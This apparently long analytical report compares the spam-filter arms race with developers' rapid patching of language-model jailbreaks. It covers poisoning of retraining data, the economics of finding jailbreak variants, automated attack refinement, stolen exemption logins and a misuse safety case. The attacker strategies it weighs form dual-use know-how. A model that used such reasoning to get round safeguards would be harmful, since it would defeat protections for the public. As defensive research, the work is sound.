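Bounties and forums can protect against malicious users only if harmless people find the same jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues say this overlap would also help monitoring, but they don't claim to have shown that it exists. Their benchmark can't test for it, because they took all six jailbreak strategies from published research.

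Some overlap between attacks is likely because attackers all target the same model and tend to find the same weaknesses. Many malicious users probably also copy published jailbreaks, since that is easier than inventing their own, and the defender can see those jailbreaks too.

The argument is less convincing for a skilled attacker. Suppose a model has 100 possible jailbreaks, of which ten are easy to find. Fifty harmless people each find one and report it, and 80% of their finds are among the easy ten. Each easy jailbreak then has a 98.5% chance of being reported at least once, and each hard one has a 10.5% chance. An attacker who searches the way they do would find an already reported jailbreak about 81% of the time. For an attacker who deliberately looks for a hard one, the figure would be only 10.5%, and doubling the number of harmless finders would raise it to 20%.

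Once the developer has blocked the jailbreaks that harmless people reported, the ones that still work are those that these people didn't find or didn't report. Harmless people could therefore have reported many of the jailbreaks that attackers used at first, but few of those that attackers use later. In Anthropic's 2025 contest, only one of 339 participants found a universal jailbreak, which suggests that few harmless people may find difficult jailbreaks in any case.

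Harmless people don't always report the jailbreaks they find, either. Someone who jailbreaks a model to write violent fiction may mean no harm, but has a reason to keep the jailbreak working. A bounty may persuade some of these people to report it, if the money is worth more to them than continued access.

So the assumption is plausible for casual misuse but weak for a determined attacker who has the resources for original work. Peng and colleagues call for more research on how people actually misuse models, which would show how many malicious users are in each group.

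### Reports from attackers

When a defender retrains a classifier on reports, the people who send the reports can influence the classifier, and some of them may be attackers. Poisoning is when an attacker corrupts the data used to retrain a classifier.

Spammers have falsified user reports on a large scale. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) examined four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on their own messages, which kept the sending addresses in use for longer. Their method detected 1.1 million accounts that were probably hijacked, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Bursztein (2018), who worked against abuse at Google, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that the most common kind of poisoning he and his colleagues saw was attempts to skew a classifier by polluting its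 training data.

An attacker can poison a filter without any false labels. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) demonstrated this in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, using SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They imagined an organisation that retrains the filter every week or so on everyone's mail. The attacker can write the body of an email but not its headers, and the organisation always correctly labels the attacker's messages as spam.

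In the dictionary attack, each message contains a huge list of ordinary words. The filter learns to associate these words with spam and becomes more likely to flag legitimate mail that uses them. When 101 of about 10,000 training messages (1%) were attack messages, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The word list for this version came from postings to online discussion groups, and it did more damage than a standard English dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. People who keep losing good mail are likely to switch the filter off and then see all the spam.

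The naive Bayes filter from earlier, with 1,020 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, is simpler than SpamBayes but shows why 1% of the messages can have such a large effect. A word that appears in two of the legitimate messages and none of the spam has a ratio of about 1/3, so it counts slightly in a message's favour. If 20 dictionary messages, about 1% of the total, enter the data as spam, the ratio rises to 6.7. Three such words in one email would multiply the odds that it is spam by about 300. The attack works mainly through the many words that are rare in the training data, because it affects common words less. "Meeting", for example, would still count in a message's favour, though by 4 to 1 instead of 21 to 1.

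The attack is easier to notice than you would expect from the 1% figure, because the attack messages are so long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other mail combined.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a focused attack, which tries to block one particular email. For example, a dishonest contractor might send spam containing the names of rival companies and their products so that the filter blocks the rivals' bids. The researchers targeted 20 legitimate emails, one at a time, and added 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000. Even when the attacker could guess only 30% of the words in the target, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

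They proposed two defences. One tests each new message before the filter learns from it. It trains a small filter with and without the message, tries both versions on 50 other emails, and rejects the message if it causes too many errors. In a preliminary test, this caught every dictionary message and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It could not detect the focused attack, because the damage appears only when the target email arrives, and the 50 test emails may include nothing like it. Sangfor's rule that a new classifier must not lose much accuracy on earlier threats probably has the same limitation, since it can reveal damage only to what the company tests.

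The other defence resets the thresholds after each round of training. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so a higher threshold may still separate them. With this defence the filter never classed legitimate mail as spam. But it classed almost all the spam as "unsure", even when the attack was only 1% of the mail, so users would have had to sort most of the spam themselves.

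The attack may have been rare in practice. Mason (2008) wrote in *interesting paper*, a message to the SpamBayes mailing list, that he had not seen spammers use attacks of this sort. Spammers had less to gain from ruining a filter than from getting their own advertisements through it, which may be why false "not spam" votes became common instead.

Zheleva and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of false reports by giving each user who reports spam a trust level. A user's trust rises when their reports agree with those of other trusted users, and falls faster when their reports turn out to be wrong. The system blocks a spam campaign once the combined trust of the users who reported it is high enough. In simulations, it kept the damage within reasonable limits unless the attacker controlled most of the provider's accounts.

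When one report was enough to block a campaign, a group of 34,803 trusted users, less than 1% of the provider's accounts, caught about 44% of the known spam campaigns that had got past the existing filter. Requiring several of them to agree made it harder for a single attacker to mislead the system, but it caught far fewer campaigns.

Language model developers face the same threat. *Rapid Poison* (2026) found that an attacker could corrupt the training data used in rapid response by poisoning 1% of it. Developers can't easily protect themselves by waiting for many people to agree, because a new jailbreak may produce only one or two reports. But with so few, staff can examine each report closely before using it, which no email provider could do with 1.5 million a day.

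## Whether a patch holds against the attacker's next variant

Once a developer has trained a classifier to block a jailbreak, attackers will look for a modified version that still works. Spammers did the same after each filter update and often succeeded, yet spam stayed tolerable. Filters only had to make most variants too much work to be worth finding.

### The cost condition

A patch holds if finding a new variant costs the attacker more than the variant earns before the defender blocks it:

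c > u × t × m

Here c is the cost of finding a variant that works, u is the number of times the attacker uses it per day, t is the exposure window in days, and m is the profit per use. A broad patch raises c because it also blocks the variants that are easiest to find. A fast patch lowers t.

Two tricks that spammers used against Hotmail in 2003 differed greatly in how well a filter that had learned one version could catch the next. One trick was to write ordinary letters as numeric codes, which the recipient's screen turned back into letters. Legitimate mail rarely does this, so Hotmail could treat the codes themselves as a sign of spam, and the share of its incoming spam that used the trick fell from 5% to zero by 2004. The other trick was to break up words with invisible formatting codes. Spammers could do this in many ways, some of them hard to detect, so they still had plenty of options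 after a filter learned one version. The share of spam that used this trick rose from 7% to 15% over the same period.

### What a spam campaign earned

Spammers don't publish financial accounts, so *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) measured a campaign's sales from inside Storm, the botnet that sent it. Storm's operators passed instructions to some hijacked computers through others that acted as relays. The researchers ran eight relays of their own and changed the links in the spam instructions that passed through them, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy that took no payment details. The altered campaign targeted almost 350 million addresses over 26 days and produced 28 attempted purchases, worth $2,731.88 in total.

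That is about $7.90 per million messages. The pharmacy would probably have kept around half, leaving the spammer roughly $4. Firms that sent spam for hire charged a little under $80 per million, about 20 times what the spammer would have earned. Kanich and colleagues therefore suspect that Storm's operators ran the campaign themselves, for little more than the cost of two or three good programmers.

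The researchers' relays handled about 1.5% of the botnet. If the rest earned at the same rate, the whole campaign would have taken in about $7,000 a day, and the spammer's half would have been $3,500. The table shows how much programming that half would pay for at an assumed $50 an hour, if the whole botnet used one variant at a time and a blocked variant earned nothing.

| Time until filters block the variant | Spammer's earnings from it | Hours of programming this pays for |
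|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $146 | 3 |
| 1 day | $3,500 | 70 |
| 1 week | $24,500 | 490 |

These figures depend on 28 sales in one campaign, and the researchers warn against applying their rates to other spam. Even if the true earnings were several times higher, a spammer facing a filter that reacted within an hour would earn only enough to pay for about a day of work on finding the next variant.

A fast reaction achieves much less if the attacker can produce the next variant with almost no effort. A major blocklist took a median of about an hour and a half to list the computers in the Storm botnet that it added after they began sending. Blocklists stopped three quarters of the pharmacy messages, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), a summary of a research paper with the same title. The botnet kept sending messages, since its operators could easily replace a listed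 computer. Kanich and colleagues estimate that the emails Storm sent to spread the infection could add 3,500 to 8,500 computers to the botnet a day.

### Thin margins

A filter can put a spammer out of business without stopping all his mail. Suppose a spammer earns $100 for every million messages that reach an inbox and spends $5 for every million he sends. If filters stop 90% of his mail, he earns $10 per million sent and keeps $5. If they stop 95%, he earns only enough to cover his sending costs.

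Some early supporters of statistical filters expected them to end spam. The programmer Graham (2002) received about 45 spam messages a day, but his filter let only about one a week into his inbox. He wrote that spammers would give up if everyone's filter worked this well. *Spam Filtering’s Last Stand?* (2002), a blog post about a filter called SpamSieve, quotes his reasoning that spammers are businessmen who get at best 15 responses per million messages, so any filter that lowers the response rate makes spam worthwhile for fewer of them.

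In 2010, spammers still sent about 90% of all email. Filters had reduced what each message earned, but spammers had also cut the cost of sending it. Kanich and colleagues write that blocklists led spammers to build botnets, and that content filters led them to vary every message and send even more. Sending more helps a campaign only if it still makes a profit, however small, on each million messages.

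The puzzles that email services set to block automatic sign-ups became much less effective because of a similar fall in costs. The advertised pay for solving them fell from nearly $10 per thousand in 2007 to $1 per thousand in 2009, according to Conversable Economist. At Storm's rate of $4 per million messages, an account that sends 1,000 messages before the provider closes it earns 0.4 cents, so it loses money if the puzzle costs one cent to solve but makes money if the puzzle costs a tenth of a cent. A defence can therefore stop holding even if nobody finds a flaw in it, though the break-even point is uncertain because mail from a reputable service probably earned more than Storm's.

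Thin margins limited what spammers could spend on research into beating filters. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide, while spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. Rao and Reiley also suggest pursuing the fairly small number of financial institutions that process payments for spam-advertised goods, which would raise spammers' costs however they worded their messages.

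### A prediction that filters would fail

In 2002 the blogger Jeremy Bowers argued that statistical filters were the last line of defence against spam and would eventually fail. In *Arms Race* he described a cycle that he thought every earlier technique had followed. Early users get excellent results, a major internet provider adopts the technique, and spammers find a way round it and share it. The defenders then block only a fraction of the spam until they give up and try something new. He predicted that Bayesian filters would be largely useless three months after a major provider began using them.

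About four years later, in *The War On Spam*, Bowers admitted that he had been wrong, but he still doubted that filters could withstand a well-chosen poisoning attack. He had never seen an attack like the one he would have written. His explanation was that spammers were not capable enough, and that anyone clever enough to destroy the filters could find legal work that paid better.

Bowers seems to have been right about the weakness. Nelson and colleagues' dictionary attack exploited it in 2008, although spammers apparently made little use of such attacks. Bowers's low opinion of spammers is harder to accept in full, since the people who built Storm were evidently competent engineers. But if spam paid badly, few people skilled enough to defeat a retrained filter would have made a career of it, and those who did would have had little reason to spend months on the problem. His explanation is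 therefore compatible with Graham's argument about thin margins.

The explanation is less reassuring for language models. Spam stayed tolerable because most spammers lacked the skill or the incentive to beat the filters, and the few who had both did little damage. With language models, one such attacker may be enough to cause a catastrophe. A better-paid job may also have little appeal for someone who wants to kill people for political or religious reasons.

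### An attacker who needs one answer

For people who misuse language models for profit, the cost condition works much as it did for spam. FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak of the most resistant models would cost $14,000 or more. A business that earned as much as Storm's pharmacy campaign would need at least four days to recover that amount. If the developer patched each jailbreak within a day, the business would lose money on every one.

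Someone who wants a single dangerous answer has no profit margin to protect, and a patch can't take back an answer that he has already received. (Spammers were more exposed in this respect, because a tenth of the visits to the Storm pharmacy came between a week and a month after the message, and closing the site would have lost those customers.) The speed of the patch drops out of the condition, which becomes:

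c > the most that the attacker can and will spend

The difference is large even if both attackers face the same classifier. Suppose each attempt at a new variant takes $200 worth of work and one attempt in 100 succeeds. A working variant then costs $20,000 on average. Storm's operators would have needed nearly six days of uninterrupted use to earn that back, so a patch within a day would hold against them. An attacker who wants one answer may not count his time as a cost, and if he makes five attempts a day, he has about a 65% chance of getting it within three weeks.

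Repeated attempts do carry a risk of being caught. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding and a probability d that the developer identifies and stops the attacker, the chance that he succeeds first is about

p / (p + d)

If p and d are both 1%, the attacker has an even chance of succeeding before he is stopped. If d rises to 4%, his chance falls to 20%, and if a patch then halves p, it falls to 11%. Patches and monitoring reinforce each other because patches force the attacker to make more attempts, and each attempt gives the developer another chance to notice. Only cases where the developer stops the person should count toward d. Closing an account does not stop someone who can open another, as email providers learned. In 2011 Yahoo received an average of 2.5 million sign-ups a day, and Conversable Economist reports that Yahoo closed a quarter of the new accounts immediately and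 another quarter within a week.

Patching is also more useful if the attacker needs many answers. If each jailbreak stops working after 50 answers, an attacker who needs 300 has to find six jailbreaks. At $20,000 each, they would cost $120,000, which a well-funded group could afford but many individuals could not.

### Automation on both sides

Spammers varied their messages automatically before language models existed. Storm's computers wrote a different message for each recipient by filling in a template with words from lists. Such variants take almost no effort to produce, but a filter can block them together by using the parts of the template that stay the same. Whether a patch holds depends on how hard it is to find a variant that differs in a way the classifier has not learned.

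Language models are probably also making it easier for attackers to produce the next variant. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Testers from these two government bodies built a system that refines attacks automatically, and used it to develop a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one.

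For the defender, automation makes patches faster and proliferation also makes them broader, and these improvements affect the cost condition differently. If automation halves both the attacker's cost of finding a variant and the developer's time to patch it, a business that misuses a model is no better off, since each variant costs half as much and earns half as much. An attacker who needs only one answer keeps the whole saving, so the developer has to make patches broad enough to offset it. Proliferation helps because, in the 2024 benchmark, it let a classifier block most altered forms of an attack as well as the known ones.

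A developer can also redesign its safeguards to address the type of weakness behind a jailbreak, instead of patching only that jailbreak. Anthropic did this after government testers found a sophisticated universal jailbreak. A redesign should make the attacker's next attempt harder than an ordinary patch would, because it blocks a whole group of variants at once. It is presumably slower, though, so the developer may need a temporary patch in the meantime.

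Developers can also give friendly testers much better information than attackers have. Anthropic gave the government teams unprotected versions of its models, documentation of the safeguards, and the classifiers' scores. With the scores, a tester can see whether a small change has brought an attack closer to success, whereas an outsider usually sees only an answer or a refusal. Anthropic can then use what the testers find before an attacker with less information finds the same weakness. This advantage would shrink if an attacker obtained the scores or an accurate copy of the classifier to practise on.

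### Whether jailbreaking has become more expensive

If patches and redesigns hold, finding a universal jailbreak should take more effort with each new safeguard. The clearest sign of an increase is that the time Davies's team needed to break a model rose about 40-fold, from 10 minutes to over seven hours. However, the 10-minute attack was already public, so the first time mostly reflects copying a known attack, while the second includes finding a new one.

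The two results for Anthropic's classifiers (one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours, then none in more than 1,700) are weak evidence that the newer system is stronger. If attackers found universal jailbreaks at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, they would find none in 1,700 hours about 63% of the time. The attackers and rules also differed between the two tests. The newer system could still be much stronger, and further testing would help show whether it is, since 17,000 hours without a universal jailbreak would be very unlikely at the old rate.

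FAR.AI's figures, which range from under $300 to more than $14,000, compare different developers' models in the same month, so they do not measure a trend. Their advantage is that they are in dollars rather than hours. An hour of work may produce far more attempts with an automated system than without one, which makes hours from 2025 and 2026 hard to compare. The cost in dollars accounts for at least part of this change and is closer to what an attacker has to consider.

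The evidence suggests that the best safeguards have become considerably harder to break, at least for people who start without a working jailbreak. There is too little evidence to say how much of this improvement came from patching observed attacks and how much from better initial training and design.

The gap between developers matters because attackers can choose which model to jailbreak. A good spam filter protected its own users even when other providers had poor filters, and Kanich and colleagues found many email domains that seemed to have no effective defence. Safeguards on a language model don't protect potential victims in the same way. If a model that costs $300 to jailbreak can give the same dangerous answer as one that costs $14,000, the attacker will pay $300. A developer can't raise the cost of jailbreaking the cheapest capable model by patching only its own.

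### What repeated patching costs honest users

Each patch may also block some harmless requests. Early spam filters had the same problem. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham reports that looking for the word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam, along with 1.2% of his legitimate mail. Before he tried statistics, he spent about six months writing software to recognise individual features of spam. The last few percent of spam was very hard to catch, and stricter filters blocked more legitimate mail.

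Small increases in false positives add up if the patches block different harmless requests. If each patch wrongly blocks another 0.02% of them, a service with 10 million harmless requests a day would refuse 2,000 more, which few people would notice. After 50 patches, it would wrongly refuse about 100,000 more a day, or 1%. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham judged that many people would find a filter with 1.16% false positives unacceptable, and one with less than 0.03% acceptable. Sangfor's classifier needed updates for 15 new threats in three months, and at that pace a developer would reach 50 patches in ten months.

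This is a pessimistic case, because retraining need not work like adding one rule after another. Training on disguised harmless requests, as Sangfor does, limits the increase. Resetting the threshold after each patch also limits it, but may let through some attacks that the classifier used to block. The effect on honest users depends largely on how common the attacker's disguise is in ordinary use. A patch against a role-play jailbreak is more likely to affect them than a patch against letters encoded as numbers, because many honest people ask a model to play a role and few encode their letters.

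Email providers could make such mistakes less harmful by sending doubtful mail to a junk folder, where the recipient might still find it. Many people rarely checked the folder, but some messages that would otherwise have been lost were only delayed.

An email provider can safely put suspected spam in a junk folder because the filter protects the person who opens it, and he can usually recognise an unwanted advertisement. A developer can't do the same with the answer to a blocked request, because the person waiting for it may be the attacker, and letting him inspect it would defeat the safeguard. An honest user who gets a refusal has to rephrase the question, appeal or go elsewhere. The developer therefore can't use doubtful patches as freely as an email provider could, and has to accept more false positives, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, or let more attacks through.

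One reply is that the developer could send doubtful requests to a weaker model. Honest users would still get an answer, perhaps a slightly worse one, while attackers would lose the stronger model's help. In the first section's table of invented counts, blocking everything above a score of 0.6 stops 60 harmless requests and misses 15 harmful ones. Blocking only above 0.9 and sending requests that score between 0.3 and 0.9 to the weaker model would block 5 harmless requests and reroute 595. If a weaker answer is a tenth as bad for an honest user as a refusal, honest users are about as badly off overall as before, but only 3 harmful requests reach the stronger model instead of 15.

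The other 37 harmful requests reach the weaker model, so the method works only if that model can't provide the dangerous answer or has strict safeguards of its own. This may become harder to ensure as a developer's weaker models improve. Virologists, security engineers and others whose legitimate work resembles misuse are likely to lose the most, because they may need the stronger model.

The developer also has to decide whether to tell users about the switch. If users are told, honest ones can judge the answer accordingly or ask for a review, but attackers can keep rewording the request until the stronger model answers. Keeping the switch secret slows attackers down, at least until they learn to recognise the weaker model's answers, but it leaves honest users with worse help without knowing why.

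## How much harm one missed attack can do

A spam message that gets past the filter wastes a few seconds of the recipient's time, and they can still delete it. But a developer can't take back a dangerous answer from a language model. Even if it patches the jailbreak and closes the account an hour later, the user may already have copied the answer or passed it on.

A rough calculation compares the two losses in dollars. Suppose a missed spam message wastes five seconds, worth 2.8 cents at $20 an hour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic reduced economic output by $13.8 trillion by 2024. Recipients would lose time worth that much if every spam message in the world reached an inbox for almost six years, at the 2010 rate of 230 billion a day. The $13.8 trillion does not include the pandemic's 7 to 13 million excess deaths.

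Very few misused answers could lead to anything like a pandemic. But an answer with even a one-in-a-million chance of doing so would have an expected cost of $13.8 million, as much as about 500 million missed spam messages.

Leaked answers also accumulate. Instructions for a weapon stay useful for years, whereas spam does no further harm once recipients delete it. Patching can slow the spread of those instructions but can't reduce the number of people who already have them.

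### Expected harm in a year

The number of harmful uses before a patch, a single term in the earlier formula, depends on how long the jailbreak works and how often people misuse it. Splitting that term gives:

yearly harm = new jailbreaks × exposure window × harmful uses per day × harm per use

Suppose attackers find 12 working jailbreaks a year and use each for serious harm 0.01 times a day, or once every 100 days. If the developer takes one day to detect a jailbreak and one to patch it, the exposure window is two days and the expected number of harmful uses is 12 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.24 a year. The table shows how this number changes with either delay.

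| Time to detect | Time to patch | Harmful uses per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 0.24 | 21% |
| 1 day | 1 hour | 0.125 | 12% |
| 60 days | 1 day | 7.3 | Over 99.9% |
| 60 days | 1 hour | 7.2 | Over 99.9% |

Cutting patch time from a day to an hour nearly halves the harm if detection takes a day, but reduces it by less than 2% if detection takes 60 days. A developer with such slow detection would gain far more from finding jailbreaks sooner, though this is difficult when attackers keep them private.

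The exposure window in the formula is an average, and one long delay can dominate it. Suppose the developer detects 11 of the 12 jailbreaks in a day each but takes a year to detect the last. The total exposure is then 388 days, and the last jailbreak accounts for 366 of them, or 94%. A developer who reported only the typical time from discovery to patch would seem to be doing very well, because that figure leaves out the year before the last jailbreak was discovered.

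Harm per use is the hardest term to estimate. It varies little from one spam message to the next, but one answer about a weapon may be useless without fifty others, or it may be the only information an expert still lacks.

### Projects that take longer than a patch

The best argument for reacting to jailbreaks as they appear is that serious harm often takes much longer to carry out than a jailbreak takes to patch. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need months to make a biological weapon and would ask the model dozens of questions over weeks or months. The company therefore worries less about jailbreaks that work only briefly.

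Suppose a project needs 60 answers, at one a day, and each jailbreak lasts two days, so the attacker needs 30 jailbreaks. If finding each one takes two weeks, the project will take more than a year instead of two months, and the attacker may be caught or give up.

He could instead ask all 60 questions on the first evening. This would work for questions he can foresee, such as what equipment to buy, but not for questions about an experiment that fails in the sixth week for reasons he doesn't understand. If he can foresee 40 of the questions, he still needs ten jailbreaks for the other 20. A more capable model might warn him about likely failures in its first answer, which would leave fewer questions for later.

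It is hard to say how many questions an attacker could foresee. Anthropic notes that experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill needed to turn written instructions into working results. If tacit knowledge matters a great deal, attackers will keep running into problems their instructions don't cover, and patches will interrupt them more often.

### A safety case for misuse

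In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) turned the argument based on slow projects into a procedure. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Theirs concerns a hypothetical developer whose model could help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer has to show that the model adds less than a set amount of expected harm.

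The people of concern are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers on requests and answers, checks users' identities, and bans accounts that repeatedly make suspicious requests. It pays for reports of jailbreaks and may also buy jailbreaks on black markets. Every 24 hours, it retrains the model and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has found.

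The developer first measures how much work it takes to get past these safeguards. It gives a list of harmful requests to a red team, people paid to break the safeguards, and plots the number of useful answers each tester gets against the time spent. If this effort curve showed that a tester needed 20 hours for the first answer and another 5 for the next ten, that would suggest a reusable jailbreak. The test should understate the work involved, because testers may start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order.

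The developer measures the delay from bans separately, because testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. It leaves accounts open, tells testers when they would have been banned, and adds time to their totals for each ban. A second team finds out how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If a tester would have been banned four times and a new account takes three days to obtain, the developer adds 12 days. Without identity checks, a new account might take minutes, and bans would add almost no time.

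Daily patching needs an adjustment too, because a tester with a universal jailbreak could get through the whole list in an afternoon, while a novice in the middle of a slow project could use only a few answers a day. The example therefore assumes that a novice can't benefit from more than three a day, and the test runs a patch after every three useful answers or every 24 hours, whichever comes first. If testers find few jailbreaks, the developer can give several testers edited versions of the same jailbreak to measure more reliably how well patches hold.

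### From hours of effort to expected harm

An effort curve doesn't reveal whether the effort is enough to stop anyone. Clymer and colleagues estimate this with an uplift model, which calculates how much harm the assistant adds to what would happen without it. In each case, the risk is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The uplift is the risk with the protected assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

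Safeguards enter the model as lost time. If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with an unprotected model. With safeguards they take r/Q + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time spent getting past the safeguards, taken from the effort curves. The novice has the same chance of success after the same number of answers, but gets them later:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

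If the safeguards add two days to each request by a novice who would otherwise make one a day, 30 days of progress takes 90 days. The table gives invented results for 100 attempts, assuming that even the unprotected model can't help anyone succeed within ten days.

| Novice gives up after | Attempts | Chance of success with no assistant | With an unprotected assistant | With a protected assistant |
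|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 70 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 90 days | 25 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 270 days | 5 | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| Expected successes | 100 | 0.075 | 1.07 | 0.125 |

The unprotected assistant adds 0.995 successful attacks for every 100 attempts, and the protected one adds 0.05. A novice can eventually get every answer from the protected assistant, but most people give up first, so the safeguards still remove about 95% of the added risk. All of the remaining risk comes from the five people who keep trying for nine months.

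This is a more realistic standard than asking whether anybody can jailbreak the model, but the result depends on how accurate the estimates are. Clymer and colleagues call the approach a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters and say that some of its assumptions are false, although a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. They warn that if the developer is too cautious, the evaluations may raise false alarms and burden the developer unnecessarily.

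### When the safeguards suddenly fail

Safeguards that pass the tests before release may fail afterwards, when many more people can look for jailbreaks and share them. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe therefore keeps its red team working and lets it search social media and black markets as attackers would. When the estimates suggest that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access to the model. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit "arbitrary", since the acceptable delay depends on how quickly someone could cause harm.

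A simulation of a sudden and complete failure tested whether responding within a month is fast enough. In the simulation, novices start projects at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Everyone keeps their progress and continues as fast as they would with an unprotected model. With the example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold, so a developer who acted within one month would be in time.

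The table above shows why the risk rises slowly. A novice who has spent 90 days working around the safeguards has made as much progress as he would in 30 days of unprotected help. After the safeguards fail, he needs another 60 days to reach the 2% chance of success that comes with 90 days of unprotected help. If the developer restricts access 30 days after the failure, the novice loses the assistant before he reaches that 2% chance.

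If patches don't hold, the developer can still restrict access, which doesn't require understanding how the jailbreak works. It can withdraw a dangerous model from everyone or limit it to people it has vetted, though either step would be a serious loss for honest users. A spam filter that failed for a month was a nuisance, but few email providers would have stopped delivering mail because of it.

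Anthropic exempts some vetted users from its real-time classifiers when their jobs require it. A login stolen from one of these users could be as useful as a universal jailbreak, and a patch wouldn't block it. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them, not counting a separate government service. Anthropic pays outside firms to search online black markets for leaked keys, and since November 2025 it has exempted individual employees of large organisations instead of whole organisations.

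### How far the safety case can be trusted

The safety case depends on three questionable assumptions: that only novices matter, that their projects are slow, and that someone notices when the safeguards fail.

Limiting the analysis to novices excludes experts, who could do the most with a single answer because they can tell whether it is right and may need help with only one step. Even a novice, as defined in the paper, might be able to pay for a jailbreak, since the novice's budget of up to $30,000 is about twice the $14,000 that FAR.AI gave as a minimum cost for the most resistant models. The uplift model includes the time a novice spends but not the money.

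Developers assess the danger from experts separately. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced teams produce novel chemical or biological weapons, and rated the risk low but with "substantial uncertainty". It later reached a similar conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. These findings support leaving such teams out for now, but each new model needs a new assessment. They also concern novel weapons, so they don't show how much a model could help an expert make a known one.

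The assumption about slow projects has better support, at least for biology. Anthropic describes a trial in which novices had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with an unprotected version of Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%. After two days, every participant's plan still contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

The trial also gives some reason for concern, because an attacker could gain much of the planning help in two days, which is about how long a developer who detects and patches quickly remains exposed. Claude Opus 4 dates from May 2025, and Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6, which already had the stricter safeguards. A model that shortens the laboratory work would also shorten the three months in the simulation. Clymer and colleagues say that a developer probably couldn't update quickly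 enough against much faster harms, and they leave such harms for future research.

The assumption that someone will notice is the weakest of the three. Under the safety case, the developer has a month after identifying the danger. In the simulation, that leaves about two months to discover the failure, so the 60-day delay in the earlier table would use up all of that time. The red team also has to find the jailbreak about as soon as the attackers do.

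Developers may not be watching for attacks as closely as rapid patching requires. By February 2026 Anthropic had lowered the priority of offline monitoring because the results were not "actionable enough". It still offered bounties and searched the dark web, but these methods are likely to miss jailbreaks that are kept private.

The safety case also requires the safeguards to stay switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The risk was presumably lower than it would have been on the public service, since a company knows more about its contractors than about its customers. But the gap lasted almost four times as long as the three months in the simulation, and no attacker had to find a jailbreak to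 cause it.

Other assumptions could make the estimate of harm too high or too low. The simulation makes the universal jailbreak available to every novice at once, which is pessimistic if the finder keeps it private. It also assumes that a public jailbreak doesn't lead more people to try. If news of one doubled the number of attempts, the expected harm from new projects would double.

Restricting an attacker's access doesn't undo the progress they have already made. A novice who lost access in the second month could continue on a less protected model, such as either of the two for which *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found numerous universal jailbreaks, if that model was capable enough. The month of grace therefore protects the public only if the attacker has no such model to switch to.

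### Fraud, cyberattacks and weapons

Responding to attacks after they begin works best when an attacker needs help over a long period and someone can stop the harm midway. The number of exchanges with the model is a poor measure of how long an attack takes. A person making 20 exchanges a day would need 25 days to complete an attack that requires 500, but a program sending one request a minute would finish in just over eight hours.

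The table sorts some kinds of misuse by these features. The placements are judgements, and real cases will vary.

| Misuse | Help the attacker needs | Chance to stop it midway | Likely value of a fast patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass fraud | Many answers for as long as the fraud continues | Good | High |
| Break-in directed by a person | Many answers over days or weeks | Fairly good | Moderate to high |
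| Automated attack on infrastructure | Many exchanges, possibly within hours | Poor | Low for the first attack |
| Chemical weapons | Uncertain | Some, between attacks | Moderate |
| Biological weapon made by a novice | Dozens of answers over weeks or months | Some before release, little after | High if the developer notices early |
| Biological weapon made by an expert who lacks one step | Possibly one answer | Little | Low |

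Fraud resembles spam most closely. Suppose a jailbroken model helps a gang steal $20,000 a day. The loss is $40,000 if the developer blocks the jailbreak after two days, and $1.22 million if it takes 61 days. Each theft may badly hurt its victim, but later thefts can still be prevented. Banks can also sometimes stop a payment after the gang has used the model.

Developers do catch some of this misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, cyber operations and biological misuse. These cases can't establish how often developers intervene in time, because they are ones that Anthropic found and chose as especially notable or new.

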